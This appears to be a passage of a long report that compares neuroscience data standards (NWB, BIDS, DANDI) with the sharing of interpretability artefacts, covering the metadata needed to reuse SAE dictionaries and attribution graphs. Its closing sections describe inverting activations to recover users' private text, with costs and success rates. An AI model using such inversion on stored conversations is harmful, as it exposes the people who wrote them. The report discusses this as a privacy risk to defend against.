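Neurodata Without Borders (NWB) is a standard for recordings of neurons and the accompanying behaviour. INCF's *New paper about the Neurodata Without Borders (NWB) standards effort* (2022) dates its start to mid-2014 and lists the Allen Institute and the Kavli Foundation among the founders. *The Neurodata Without Borders ecosystem for neurophysiological data science* (Rübel, Tritt and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first version covered too few kinds of experiment and had no reliable software. NWB's developers redesigned it and released version 2.0 in January 2019. The new design separates the description of the data, the way a computer stores them and the programs that read them, so developers can support a new storage system without changing the definition of, say, a voltage recording.

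An NWB file for one session with a mouse could contain the date and start time, the animal's species and age, the probe model, the recorded voltages and a video of the animal. A voltage recording is stored as an ElectricalSeries, which must include the unit of measurement. It must also refer to a table of electrode locations, because the voltages mean little to someone who doesn't know where in the brain they came from.

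All the recordings in a file use a common clock, even if different machines made them. A regularly sampled recording needs only a starting time and a rate:

time = starting time + sample number ÷ samples per second

Suppose the probe started at 12.5 seconds and took 30,000 samples per second, while the camera started at 10 seconds and took 60 frames per second. Sample 90,000 from the probe and frame 330 from the camera both fall at 15.5 seconds, so a researcher can see what the mouse was doing when a neuron fired.

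The same file can hold processed results, such as each neuron's spike times, and an optional link to the scripts that produced them. In *Open Data In Neurophysiology*, Gillon, Baker and colleagues (2025) suspect that storing a full history of the processing in separate systems would be more practical than adding it to the file, because NWB files are already complicated to make.

BIDS lets specialists keep their existing file formats, but NWB requires the measurements to be inside the NWB file. *A comparison of neuroelectrophysiology databases* notes that this requirement gives laboratories more conversion work but makes the data more uniform and lets software compress them and read them in small pieces.

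A laboratory with a new kind of data can write an NWB extension. One published extension stores the output of large brain simulations. It extends NWB's general type for measurements over time with a link to a table of the simulated cells' parts. Other people can find the extension in a public catalogue and use it immediately. If it becomes popular, its owners can propose adding it to the core standard, which requires reviews by NWB's technical team, a working group and the public. Laboratories can therefore test an extension on real data before anyone has to agree on it, though two groups might write incompatible extensions for the same purpose.

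### Why laboratories adopted the standards

Archives gave laboratories an immediate reason to use common formats. OpenNeuro and DANDI both reject data in the wrong format. DANDI requires NWB for recordings of neurons and BIDS for brain scans. In return, researchers get free storage and a permanent identifier they can cite.

Funders then required more researchers to use archives. The BRAIN Initiative's 2019 policy requires grant holders to submit their data to one of its archives every six months. The data stay private until the first related paper is published or the grant ends, whichever comes first. An NIH-wide policy, in effect since January 2023, also requires applicants in other fields to have a plan for managing and sharing data.

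The consequences for researchers who don't comply are less clear. Iyer and colleagues found no penalties in the 2019 policy. Under the 2023 policy, NIH can terminate a grant, but nobody knows how willing its officials will be to do so, although they do read the plans. In October 2023, NIH's mental health institute received 157 plans for research with human participants and gave 14% of them a C and 22% a D, grades that usually mean revising the plan or starting again. Plans for other research did worse. Staff thought this was because human data more often had an established archive, so applicants could promise to follow its rules. The funder doesn't have to write a format into its policy if a suitable archive already enforces one.

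Researchers also get useful software. A BIDS App is an analysis program, packaged with everything it needs to run, that works directly on a BIDS dataset. The best known is fMRIPrep, which prepares brain scans for analysis and has been run several thousand times a week. In one study that Poldrack describes, 70 teams analysed the same dataset. BIDS let them all understand the files without lengthy explanations, though their results still varied widely because they chose different methods. For NWB, the Neurosift application displays DANDI's recordings in a web browser.

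Many laboratories still needed help converting their data. *NeuroConv* (Mayorquin, Baker and colleagues, 2025) presents a program, developed with more than 50 laboratories, that converts 47 formats to NWB. Converting a supported format takes about five lines of code. The program reads the recording and any settings the equipment saved, and the researcher fills in the rest. The session's start time is required, so the researcher must enter it if the equipment didn't save it.

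It is hard to say which of these influences mattered most. BIDS already had a large community by March 2019, so it didn't need a funder's mandate to get started. NWB's redesigned standard, the BRAIN policy and DANDI's first grant all date from 2019, so their effects on NWB's adoption are almost impossible to separate. Poldrack and colleagues also warn that any such project owes part of its success to luck.

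### How widely do laboratories use them?

| Date | Standard | Extent of use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | NWB | More than 53 laboratories and organizations | Rübel and colleagues |
| June 2023 | BIDS | More than 850 datasets from over 34,000 people on OpenNeuro | Poldrack and colleagues |
| June 2023 | BIDS | Probably well over 100,000 datasets in total, most of them not public | Poldrack and colleagues |
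| 2025 | NWB | More than 350 open datasets on DANDI, about 350 terabytes | The Transmitter |

The first figure is uncertain, because Rübel and colleagues give "more than 36 labs" later in the same paper. DANDI's overall size would overstate the use of NWB, because DANDI also holds microscope images and brain scans in other formats.

Almost all of these figures come from people who work on the standards. The journal eLife initially rejected *The Neurodata Without Borders ecosystem for neurophysiological data science* because its reviewers thought it read like an advertisement and wanted a fairer comparison with other formats. None of the figures measures the share of laboratories that use a standard. Gillon and colleagues, who support open data, still describe the adoption of open practices in neurophysiology as limited.

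### Work that benefits someone else

Preparing data for sharing takes time, and most of the benefit goes to other people. *Making data sharing easier for neuroscience* (Kim, 2023) reports on a 2023 meeting in London where Martin Haesemeyer pointed out that laboratories like his, which studies how young zebrafish respond to temperature, usually write their own code and arrange data in their own way. Changing to a new standard would take them a lot of time. NeuroConv can't do all of the conversion for them, because home-made formats often change from one experiment to the next, and important details may exist only in a notebook.

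In the blog post *Open Data in Neurophysiology*, Dehghani, who helped organize a conference on the subject, argues that universities and funders give too little credit for work such as documenting datasets. A researcher who spends a month on this has a month less to write papers, which count for more in job applications.

Researchers who find an archive too demanding can often go elsewhere. In *Incentivizing data-sharing in neuroscience*, an essay in The Transmitter, Maryann Martone observes that general-purpose repositories require very little. Some specialized ones have relaxed their rules to keep contributors, which has made their data less useful. Martone, who has a stake in a company that makes research software, would rather pay for curators. At SPARC, an NIH project on the nerves that control internal organs, strict requirements led to many angry emails at first. Curators helped contributors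 meet them, and one young researcher wrote a program to guide contributors step by step. Many contributors later said they would keep using SPARC after their project funding ended.

This is partly a return to the arrangement that OpenfMRI couldn't sustain, but SPARC's curators and contributors had a written standard to work from, and software could gradually take over the routine work.

Laboratories can also benefit from putting their data in a common format. Saskia de Vries of the Allen Institute told the London meeting that scientists are the biggest reusers of their own data. If a student leaves, a colleague can still find and understand the recordings.

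### A lighter alternative

The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of 22 laboratories that records neurons across the mouse brain, developed a simpler system called the Open Neurophysiology Environment (ONE). A file name such as spikes.times.npy gives the type of object (spikes) and the property stored (times). Its *Introduction to ONE (Open Neurophysiology Environment)* describes three basic functions that search for experiments, list the available data and load what the user needs. The user can download one item from an experiment without the rest.

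An earlier version of International Brain Lab's *Introduction to ONE (Open Neurophysiology Environment)* allowed data providers to keep any format they liked, provided they wrote four functions to fetch and load the data. The developers expected these functions to cover about 90% of common uses. In *NDI*, García Murillo, Zhao and colleagues (2022) similarly propose standardizing how programs request data instead of the file format.

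This arrangement is much less work for a laboratory with years of recordings in its own format, but somebody has to maintain the functions. They stop working if the laboratory closes its server, while an NWB file on another computer remains readable.

A group can also combine the two approaches by using a light convention for daily work and converting the data when it publishes them. *A modular architecture for organizing, processing and sharing neurophysiology data* (2023) describes the collaboration's own system for collecting and searching data from its members. The collaboration's brain-wide recordings also appear to be available through DANDI.

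### Seven archives with few connections

The BRAIN Initiative's seven archives mostly grew out of the needs of separate research communities. Iyer and colleagues see this as an advantage because each archive can adapt to its users. DABI, for example, gives extensive personal help to people who upload recordings.

The archives work together much less well. NEMAR and OpenNeuro are the exception, because NEMAR's founders planned it as a gateway to OpenNeuro's electrical and magnetic recordings. Someone working in DANDI can't open data held by another archive, and DABI has no working connection to any of the other six. A common format doesn't solve this by itself. DANDI and OpenNeuro both accept BIDS, but users still have to search them separately or download a dataset from one and upload it to the other.

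This also makes extra work for contributors. A laboratory that combines brain scans, microscope images and recordings of neurons may have to learn the procedures of several archives. NIH's mental health institute also requires some grant holders to use its own archive, so they have to prepare a second copy of the same data. One policymaker told Iyer and colleagues that it wasn't clear which database investigators were supposed to use.

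Four of the seven archives do share an index for data from a large project on brain cell types. The index helps people find related data in different archives, but if it stopped working, they could have trouble locating much of the project's output. Iyer and colleagues say many of these problems arose because the archives opened first and their staff had to work out common identifiers and descriptions afterwards.

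### What interpretability has and what it lacks

In interpretability, SAELens already gives publishers a reason to make their dictionary files compatible, much as fMRIPrep does for BIDS datasets. But SAELens can read several layouts, so publishers have little reason to agree on one. In this respect, SAELens is closer to ONE than to BIDS.

Converting activations to a common format should be easier than converting neuroscience data. A program that records activations already has the model's name, the hook point and the text, and can save them automatically, whereas neuroscientists often have to find the equivalent details in a notebook. AI coding agents could also write many of the converters, and Mayorquin and colleagues are developing such an agent for NWB.

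A few organizations also produce most of the large dictionaries. This could make agreement much quicker, since a format that Google DeepMind adopted would immediately cover hundreds of them. Early on, OpenNeuro was the only large database to adopt BIDS, and volunteers had to convert some of the biggest collections themselves. The organizations that produce dictionaries also get more credit for sharing than a typical laboratory does, because they can publish a set of dictionaries as a paper, but people who correct labels or maintain converters get no such credit.

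Interpretability research has no equivalent of OpenNeuro's entry requirement. Researchers can upload dictionaries to Hugging Face in any layout, and no archive with strict rules is popular enough to change their habits. A funder's mandate would have limited reach because companies pay for the largest dictionaries themselves. Philanthropic funders could still set conditions for the academic groups and small organizations they support, but they would need a suitable archive to send people to.

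Interpretability is also a much younger field than human brain imaging, which was more than 30 years old when work on BIDS began. By then, brain imaging researchers had settled on common kinds of experiment and, for MRI, a common image format. Neuronpedia, by contrast, had to add several new kinds of object in 2026 alone. NWB's approach to extensions may suit interpretability better, because researchers can use a new data type before the whole community has approved it.

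BIDS began with raw scans, and its community needed about three more years to agree on basic rules for processed data, which was harder to standardize. Interpretability researchers would have to start with processed data, because that is what they most want to share. Raw activations are fairly simple to describe, but dictionaries, feature records, labels and attribution graphs are all results of processing. There would also be few people to maintain the format. When Gorgolewski left, BIDS had a community large enough to elect new leaders, whereas SAELens still depends heavily on David Chanin.

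## What must a record contain so that another group can reuse it?

Joseph Bloom published dictionaries for the residual stream of GPT-2 small in February 2024, according to the release dates on Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small*. Another researcher soon tested them by replacing GPT-2's activations with a dictionary's reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. With one early-layer dictionary, GPT-2's loss, the usual measure of prediction error, rose from about 3.3 to 6.45, even though the dictionary explained 95% of the variance in the activations. Bloom's own tests had found little damage to the model's predictions.

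The two researchers compared their code and suspected a wrong hook point, padding, different text, and an offset that one program might not have subtracted. A third researcher traced the disagreement to the length of the excerpts. Bloom had trained and tested the dictionaries on excerpts of 128 tokens, while the other test used longer ones. On 128-token excerpts, the results agreed. *GPT2 Small SAEs*, the description published with the weights, gives the learning rate, the number of training tokens and the size of the data buffer. The context size of 128, which would have explained the disagreement, is in the settings on Neuronpedia's *2-RES-JB*.

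### Failing without an error message

An SAE can run on any activations whose vectors have the right width, as the SAELens documentation notes. This makes SAEs easy to use with different software, but it also means that most mistakes don't stop the program.

The table uses the earlier toy dictionary, with its eight directions and offset of −2, as an example. The first row is the activation the dictionary reconstructed well, and the other rows are vectors it wasn't made for.

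| Input | Vector | Active features | Reconstruction | Squared length lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct activation | (2, 2, 2, 5) | 2 | (1.75, 1.75, 1.75, 4.75) | 0.7% |
| Same activation, wrong scale | (4, 4, 4, 10) | 6 | (7, 6, 6, 13) | 18% |
| Wrong hook point: the MLP's update alone | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 100% |
| Very large first token | (40, 0, 0, 0) | 5 | (74, 0, 0, 0) | 72% |

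Doubling the activation triples the number of active features, because an offset of −2 no longer filters out the weak matches. The MLP's update has the right width but is too small for any feature to pass the filter. The last row imitates the first token of a text, which has an unusually large activation in many language models. If the other 99 tokens of a 100-token text each have a squared error of 0.25, this one token raises the average to almost 12.

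Real activations also vary in magnitude from layer to layer. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* argues that ordinary SAEs work poorly with this variation, and proposes an SAE that normalizes its input.

### A mismatch on Gemma

*The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, a report to Google by the user ShayanShamsi, describes using a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The dictionary was for the base version of the model, but the activations came from the chat-tuned version. The dictionary had about 16,000 features, and its folder name listed an average L0 (the number of features active on a token) of 68. On an 83-token text, the first token activated 5,245 features, almost a third of the dictionary, while the other tokens activated between 56 and 155. These counts include only features with a strength above 1, so the full numbers may be higher.

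A member of the Google team replied that this was expected. Chat-tuned models generally have larger activations, so more features become active, as in the toy example with the wrong scale. The team member didn't discuss the first token separately.

The average L0 for this text is 167 with the first token and 105 without it, both far above 68. One code example in SAELens' *Usage Guide* averages over every token and another leaves out the first, so two people who follow different examples could publish quite different sparsity figures for the same dictionary.

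### What to record about activations

A record has to identify the exact model. "Gemma 2 9B" could mean the base or the chat-tuned version, and a reader can't tell which from the vectors' width because it is the same for both. Developers sometimes replace the files behind a model's name, so the record also needs a revision code. It should give the numerical precision too, because rounding can switch features on or off.

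A record must also name the tokenizer and describe how the text was prepared. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* lists four ready-made versions of OpenWebText, a popular collection of web pages, each for a different tokenizer and split into excerpts of 1,024, 2,048 or 8,192 tokens. SAELens' settings also control which markers go at the start of a text and between documents. The name "OpenWebText" alone could mean any of these versions, or the 128-token excerpts that Bloom used.

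A record may need to define its hook point as well as name it. candle-mi, an interpretability library for the Rust programming language, defines attention output as the vector after the last linear step, whereas Gemma Scope used the vector before it. candle-mi also specifies that query vectors come from before the model adds information about word order. Layer numbers can also be off by one. Hugging Face's standard library returns a list of residual-stream vectors that starts with the input to the first layer, so the output of layer 12 is item 13, counting from zero. dams2005's *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* avoids some of this confusion by specifying that the activations come from after each layer.

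Software can also change activations without changing the model's predictions. By default, TransformerLens rearranges a model's weights into a mathematically equivalent form that is easier to analyse, which changes some internal vectors. SAELens' developers warn that this may break a dictionary and recommend loading the model without this processing. Checking that the model still writes sensible text wouldn't reveal the problem.

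The silent errors that Dumas describes came from version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library. Llama and Qwen layers had previously returned a package whose first item held the activations for all the texts in a batch. After the update they returned the activations directly, so code that took the first item got the activations for only the first text. Dumas' nnterp caught this on the first day because it tests every model as it loads. Its tests, which Dumas calls sanity checks rather than guarantees, check for instance that the outputs have the expected shape and that changing an activation affects the result.

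If every record had included the library version, people could at least have found the data that needed checking. A record should also identify the program that ran the model, because a repository may switch programs. In early 2026 Neuronpedia was using NNsight for Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss. By the end of August it ran all its production work on its own program, interp-engine.

### How to keep each activation with its token

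When one GPU processes one short text, the activations are recorded in reading order. Goodfire's recording of Kimi K2 was out of order because SGLang rearranges text to keep the GPUs busy. It joins tokens from unrelated documents into one long list and splits long documents into chunks, which it may process at different times.

Suppose that SGLang processes at most four tokens of a document at once. Document A has six tokens, B has three and C has two. The first pass contains the first four tokens of A and all of B. The second contains the rest of A and all of C. Some of the rows look like this, counting from zero:

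| Pass | Row | Document | Chunk starts at | Place in chunk | Position in document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | A | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Row 1 of the second pass is the last token of A, but nothing in the vector itself reveals this. The software has to work it out:

position in document = start of chunk + place in chunk

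Goodfire's program sends a small record along with each block of activations as it leaves the GPU. Before saving anything, another part of the program splits the block into documents and adds a sequence ID, token offsets and chunk indices, which later programs can use to reassemble each document. Some of SGLang's own fields were useful only with extra care. For example, seq_lens has different meanings when the model is processing input and when it is generating output.

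Splitting the model across eight GPUs also complicated recording. Goodfire recorded the residual stream just after the GPUs combined their results. Recording earlier would have produced fragments that someone had to reassemble, and saving the combined vector on every GPU would have produced duplicates.

An archive should store the token IDs next to the activations. If the link between them were lost, a team that only wants to train a dictionary might not notice, because training can use the vectors in any order. But the excerpts for a feature would later highlight the wrong words, and a language model would write labels from those excerpts. A code change that Ecosyste.ms lists for EleutherAI's labelling software stores the token IDs with the activations, as the "primary source of truth".

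Smaller projects can use something simpler. The saev library for image models stores activations in numbered binary files and describes them in a separate metadata.json, which its later steps read. For 1.2 million images and one layer, the binary files take up 723 gigabytes. Without metadata.json, it would be hard to work out what they contain.

### What to record about dictionaries and graphs

A dictionary's record must include all of these fields too, because a dictionary works properly only on the kind of activations it was trained on. It must also include the scaling, whether to subtract the decoder's offset first, and the rule that decides which features are active. That rule can differ between training and use. SAELens trains BatchTopK dictionaries by fixing the average number of active features across a batch of tokens, but saves them as JumpReLU dictionaries with thresholds, because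 under the training rule a feature's strength on one text would depend on which other texts were in the batch.

Loading software can also introduce errors. A September 2025 fix in SAELens' *Releases* (2025) makes the library "properly convert" its older TopK dictionaries. Anyone who loaded one with an earlier release may have used faulty weights, so papers should give the versions of both the training and loading software.

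Evaluation scores are useful only if the record defines them. The researchers who disagreed about Bloom's dictionaries also got very different mean squared errors. Only one of them divided the error by the variance of the activations. Both averaged the squared errors over the numbers in each vector, although the usual definition adds them up. For GPT-2 small, averaging makes the error 768 times smaller.

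A well-defined score can still turn out to be a bad one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the most common set of tests for SAEs, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. Results from the other measures varied more than expected when only the test's random seed changed. If a record names each measure and its settings, users can ignore scores from the discredited measures and repeat the other tests.

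Some records contain very little information. For example, the description of a GPT-2 dictionary uploaded as *SAE* gives the model, "layer 6", the training text and the number of tokens, but not the hook point or the context length. The average L0 is 3,058.6, about half of the dictionary's 6,144 features. The description doesn't contain enough to tell whether this is a very poor SAE or a good one that someone tested on the wrong activations.

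Feature records also need details of a second set of texts, the ones used to produce the excerpts and statistics. For example, for a transcoder on the chat-tuned Gemma 3 27B, Neuronpedia lists 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens from two collections of chatbot conversations, along with the path to the weights.

An attribution graph depends on one prompt and a set of transcoders, so its record should include the exact tokens, every transcoder and the program that made the graph. It should also include the pruning settings, because the program removes minor features and a reader might otherwise think they were never active. The record needs the feature labels too, because they strongly affect how a reader interprets the graph. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a feature that an older method labelled "citation numbers". The new method labelled it "say 8", because the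 next token was always "8".

### What the existing standards leave out

Several existing tools and formats cover part of this:

| Standard | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SAELens configuration | Model, hook point, training text, context size, scaling | Often the exact revision of the model and text |
| Neuronpedia identifier | Model, group of features, feature number | Version, sparsity, exact hook point |
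| Neuronpedia graph validator | Structure of a graph file | Whether the contents are right |
| interp-engine | Names for 34 places in a model | Text, scaling and dictionary settings |
| safetensors | Name, shape and number format of each array | What the arrays mean |
| Croissant | Files, fields, source and licence of a dataset | Hook points, tokenizers, dictionaries |

SAELens comes closest to providing a full record for dictionaries. It saves a configuration file with every SAE it trains, and others can copy the settings for their own training. Publishers who use other software name the fields differently. For example, Llama Scope's files have "hook_point_in" where SAELens has "hook_name", so someone has to write a loader to translate them.

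Neuronpedia's feature identifiers, such as gemma-2-2b/3-gemmascope-att-16k/4232, are short enough to put in a paper, and a program can use them to fetch the feature. The middle part includes the layer and width, but Gemma Scope has SAEs that share both and differ in sparsity, so readers have to look up which one Neuronpedia used. Neuronpedia has complete exports for only some SAEs.

Neuronpedia's validator for attribution graphs is interpretability's closest equivalent to the checking program for brain scans. Researchers paste in a graph file and get a list of errors and missing fields. The rules are based on Anthropic's original file format. Groups with their own software have used them, including Goodfire for GPT-2 small and EleutherAI for another small model. A graph can pass and still be wrong, for example if its maker fed the transcoders activations with the wrong scale.

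interp-engine provides more than a list of hook point names. Lin compared its outputs for more than 50 models with those of other interpretability software and Hugging Face's library, found several incorrect outputs in the other programs, and helped fix them. The announcement doesn't list these errors, so people who used those programs before August 2026 can't tell from it whether their results were affected. They can rerun the comparison with the public scripts.

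The last two standards come from machine learning in general. Safetensors is Hugging Face's file format for arrays of numbers, and opening such a file can't run hidden code, as it could with some older formats. The format easily holds an SAE's encoder and decoder, but it would hold a transcoder's just as easily, so the format alone doesn't show which one a file contains. Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a standard for dataset descriptions that search engines and training software can read. Interpretability researchers could extend it with fields for hook points and dictionaries instead of designing a whole format, but they would still have to agree on what the fields mean.

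### One release and the FAIR principles

The FAIR principles, released in 2016 by researchers, publishers and funders, are the best-known guidelines for sharing scientific data. FAIR stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A central aim is that programs as well as people can find and use the data. Google DeepMind's page for the chat-tuned Gemma 3 4B dictionaries, part of the Gemma Scope 2 release by McDougall and colleagues, is a good test case for these principles because the release is well organized.

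*Findable* data have a permanent identifier and a good description in a searchable index. The dictionaries are easy to find on Hugging Face and Neuronpedia. Their folder paths are unique but not permanent, since the owner can rename or delete them.

*Accessible* data can be obtained by a standard method, which may include a login. Anyone can download these records over the web. Under the principles, the description should also remain available if the data disappear, but deleting a Hugging Face page deletes its description too.

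*Interoperable* data use shared formats and vocabulary. Every dictionary has a configuration file, and SAELens can load them all. But the page's sample code uses the release name "gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post", while SAELens' guide uses "gemma-scope-2-4b-it-res". The sample code also tries to load a dictionary for layer 12, which the folder probably doesn't have, because it covers only the layers at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the depth of Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers.

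*Reusable* data have a clear licence and provenance. The page gives a clear licence and recommends dictionaries with medium sparsity and 64,000 or 256,000 features for most tasks, but it doesn't give the training text or context length. It also describes a folder of these dictionaries as trained on the 270M base model, presumably because someone copied the text from another page.

A person would probably notice that error, and so would a program, because the two models' vectors have different widths. If the page had named the 4B base model instead, the widths would have been the same, and the record would have had another mismatch like ShayanShamsi's. The FAIR principles call for detailed provenance, but a record can follow them and still contain incorrect details.

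### Is it too early for a standard?

SAELens' history gives a good reason to wait before setting a standard. Version 6 removed or replaced ten groups of training settings, and its developers said this was because best practices had changed rapidly. One group was for ghost gradients, a way to revive features that never become active. Bloom had used ghost gradients in the GPT-2 dictionaries, so a standard written in February 2024 might well have required a field for them. SAELens now lists the original SAE design and TopK as "legacy" architectures, and the newer kinds of object on Neuronpedia have no list of features.

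However, most of those removed settings describe how to train a dictionary. People who only want to use one need the model, hook point, context size and scaling, and version 6 kept all of these, though it moved or renamed some. A Jacobian lens or a natural language autoencoder would need much of the same information. But some recent models have several residual streams side by side, which interp-engine supports, and any of these fields with room for only one stream would have to change.

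Delay also leaves facts unrecorded. As with brain recordings, a coding agent can translate between formats but can't recover a fact that nobody wrote down, such as whether a group included the first token. This problem deserves more weight than the changes in SAELens, which mostly affected field names and training methods, because the documented failures came from a handful of missing facts.

A sensible compromise is to require a short list of facts now and leave the rest open. Each kind of object could have its own extra section, as in the extensions that neuroscientists use, and programs could use a version number to determine which rules apply. Each fact should appear only once, because two copies can differ. SAELens, for example, dropped its separate layer field because the hook point's name already contains the layer.

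The list should also include a small test file like the one for checking recomputed activations, with the feature strengths added. It would reveal a mismatch even if the written description contains a mistake. The following record is an illustration for an invented dictionary:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Record format | Dictionary, version 1.0 |
| Identifier | example-lab/gpt2-layer6-16k, release 2 |
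| Weights | sae_weights.safetensors, with a checksum to detect changes |
| Model and tokenizer | openai-community/gpt2, with the revision code of each |
| Hook point | Residual stream after layer 6: blocks.6.hook_resid_post in TransformerLens, output of transformer.h.6 in Hugging Face |
| Processing and precision | Original model weights, 32-bit |
| Text | OpenWebText, with revision code; 300 million tokens in excerpts of 256 |
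| First token | Start marker added; left out of training and scores |
| Scaling | Multiply activations by 0.25 before encoding |
| Encoding rule | Subtract decoder offset, then apply JumpReLU with the saved thresholds |
| Software | Name and version of every library used to record, train and load |
| Scores | Loss of 3.30 without the dictionary and 3.38 with it, on 256-token excerpts; not tested on longer text |
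| Test file | 1,000 tokens with activations and feature strengths |
| Licence | CC BY 4.0 |
| Extra section | Training method, random seed and other settings |

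## Who should be allowed to see stored activations and features?

A record of the exact model, hook point and precision lets other researchers reuse a set of activations, but it also gives them most of what they need to work out the text behind those activations. This hardly matters for a public collection such as OpenWebText, since a good archive stores the token IDs anyway, but it matters a great deal when an archive has left out someone's conversation with a chatbot to protect that person.

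### Recovering text from activations

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in almost all models of the usual design, two different texts never produce exactly the same activations. It also shows how to use this to recover a text from its activations.

As a toy example, take a model that knows three words: "yes" has the value 1, "no" has 2 and "maybe" has 4. Each activation is a single number:

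activation = value of the word + previous activation ÷ 10

The text "no maybe yes" produces 2, 4.2 and 1.42. Someone who has these numbers and knows the formula can recover the text by trying each word at each position. Only "no" gives 2 at the first position. At the second, the three words would give 1.2, 2.2 and 4.2, so the word must be "maybe". The third word can be found the same way. This takes at most 9 attempts, although there are 27 possible three-word texts.

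SIPIT, the algorithm Nikolaou and colleagues designed, does this with real models. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a 20-token text takes at most a million attempts. SIPIT needs far fewer because it calculates which tokens to try first. In a test on 100 texts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token, in an average of 28 seconds per text on one GPU. It was just as accurate on 10-token texts with versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to four bits.

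SIPIT needs the model's weights and the activations of every token at one layer. According to the proof, the last activation alone is enough to identify the text. In the toy example, the digits of 1.42 stand for the three words in reverse order. In a real model the information is much more mixed together, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work an efficient method for recovering the text from the last activation alone.

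The Llama test took about 55 seconds per token. At that speed, and at $2 per GPU-hour, recovering a million tokens would cost about $30,000, so a whole archive would be expensive to recover. A 500-token conversation would cost about $15, which makes it cheap to find out what one person wrote.

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried a different search on GPT-2's last layer, using 10-token texts from the web. It recovered 67% of the texts exactly with its standard settings, and 97.5% when it checked more candidate tokens. SIPIT was much faster and recovered all the texts in their comparison, but their method shows more about failed recoveries. Most of the errors were in common words such as prepositions, while words that carry the meaning came out almost perfectly. The attacker can also tell which results to trust, because after a wrong token the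 predicted activations stop matching the stored ones. By the end of the text, the mismatch is about ten billion times larger than for a correct recovery.

Someone with only one activation can learn something about the text it came from. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3.6 27B to write text that produces a given activation. They measured success by the cosine between the original activation and the one the new text produced, after subtracting the average activation from both. The cosine was 0.80 for a single attempt and 0.87 for the best of 64, compared with 0.60 for the best match in 10 million tokens of ordinary web text. The new text resembles the original in meaning but isn't a copy, and the cosine doesn't measure how many names or numbers it preserves.

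### What this means for private conversations

Leaving the text out of an archive doesn't protect users' privacy if the archive has every token's activation and the model is public. Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that companies storing them should have the same data-protection duties for them as for prompts. They contrast this with a 2024 opinion by Hamburg's data protection commissioner, which held that a language model's parameters aren't personal data. That opinion concerned training data, which a model's parameters mix together, whereas the activations from a conversation are specific to that conversation.

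Deleting the activation at a person's name doesn't remove the name either. In the toy example, if someone deletes 4.2, the 4 is still there in 1.42. In real models, attention similarly carries information about the name into later activations. To remove a name, an archive should replace it in the text and run the model again. Adding noise isn't reliable, since SIPIT can still recover the text if the noise is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. Enough noise to hide the text might also hide the small differences that researchers want to study.

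Releasing feature strengths instead of activations may do little to protect privacy. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) tested this with image models, keeping only the strongest 5% of the numbers in each activation. An attacker could rebuild images from these numbers with a similarity score of 0.435, where 1 is a perfect copy. When the attacker knew only the positions of these numbers, not their values, the score was still 0.428. With random positions, it fell to about 0.14. These weren't SAE features, but a list of active features could reveal the input in the same way. If a language model's feature labels are public, nobody would need an attack, because a list of active features with labels such as "pregnancy symptoms" and "overdue rent" already summarizes the conversation.

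Activations can also reveal things a user never stated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that natural language autoencoders mention traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer them from context. They released the training code and trained autoencoders for popular open models, so people outside Anthropic can do the same.

Access rules already matter to anyone who types private text into a public tool. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) explains that when someone steers a model or searches for features that respond to their own text, the site saves the new activations to avoid recomputing them. Other people can't browse these searches unless the user shares a link, and quick tests of a single feature aren't saved. Neuronpedia also exports contributions such as feature explanations to researchers, without email or IP addresses. The policy is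 reasonable for a research site, but users should treat a saved activation as they would a saved copy of their text, which can identify them even without an email address if it mentions their employer and their illness.

### One feature page, three sets of rights

A feature page combines a model, a dictionary and some text, and each may have a different owner. Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries have a CC BY 4.0 licence, so anyone can republish them as long as they give credit. To use them with Gemma 2 or Gemma 3, people must also accept Google's own terms for those models, which forbid certain uses and require anyone who redistributes a model or a derivative to pass on the restrictions.

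The rules for recorded activations are less clear. Google's terms count a new model as a derivative if its makers trained it to perform like Gemma, and the terms mention methods that use Gemma's intermediate representations. An SAE doesn't generate text or perform like Gemma in any ordinary sense. A full set of transcoders, which replaces Gemma's MLPs and is meant to preserve its predictions, is closer to the definition. Google has settled the question for its own transcoders by licensing them openly, but other groups that train transcoders on Gemma can't be as certain. An archive could ask model developers for a short statement that activations and dictionaries are free to share.

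The text used to record activations may have thousands of owners, and web collections include articles and stories whose writers never agreed to republication. A feature page shows only short excerpts, but an archive of activations for whole documents in effect distributes the documents, since anyone with the model can recover them. Builders of a new archive could avoid this problem by using text with a clear open licence. They would lose some variety, and their features might differ from those of dictionaries trained on the wider web.

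Much neuroscience data is shared under simpler terms. Iyer and colleagues note that OpenNeuro releases all its public datasets under CC0, which places no conditions on reuse. This works because the laboratory that made a brain scan can usually decide how to license it, subject to the participant's consent. But a group that records Gemma's activations on web pages owns neither the model nor the pages. Each record should therefore have separate licence fields for the model, the text and the files the group made.

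### Does removing harmful features prevent misuse?

When Goodfire put its Llama dictionaries online, it removed about 30% of the features for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures include dead features, which are never active, so the share removed as harmful could be much smaller, and the difference between the two models may have little to do with harmful content.

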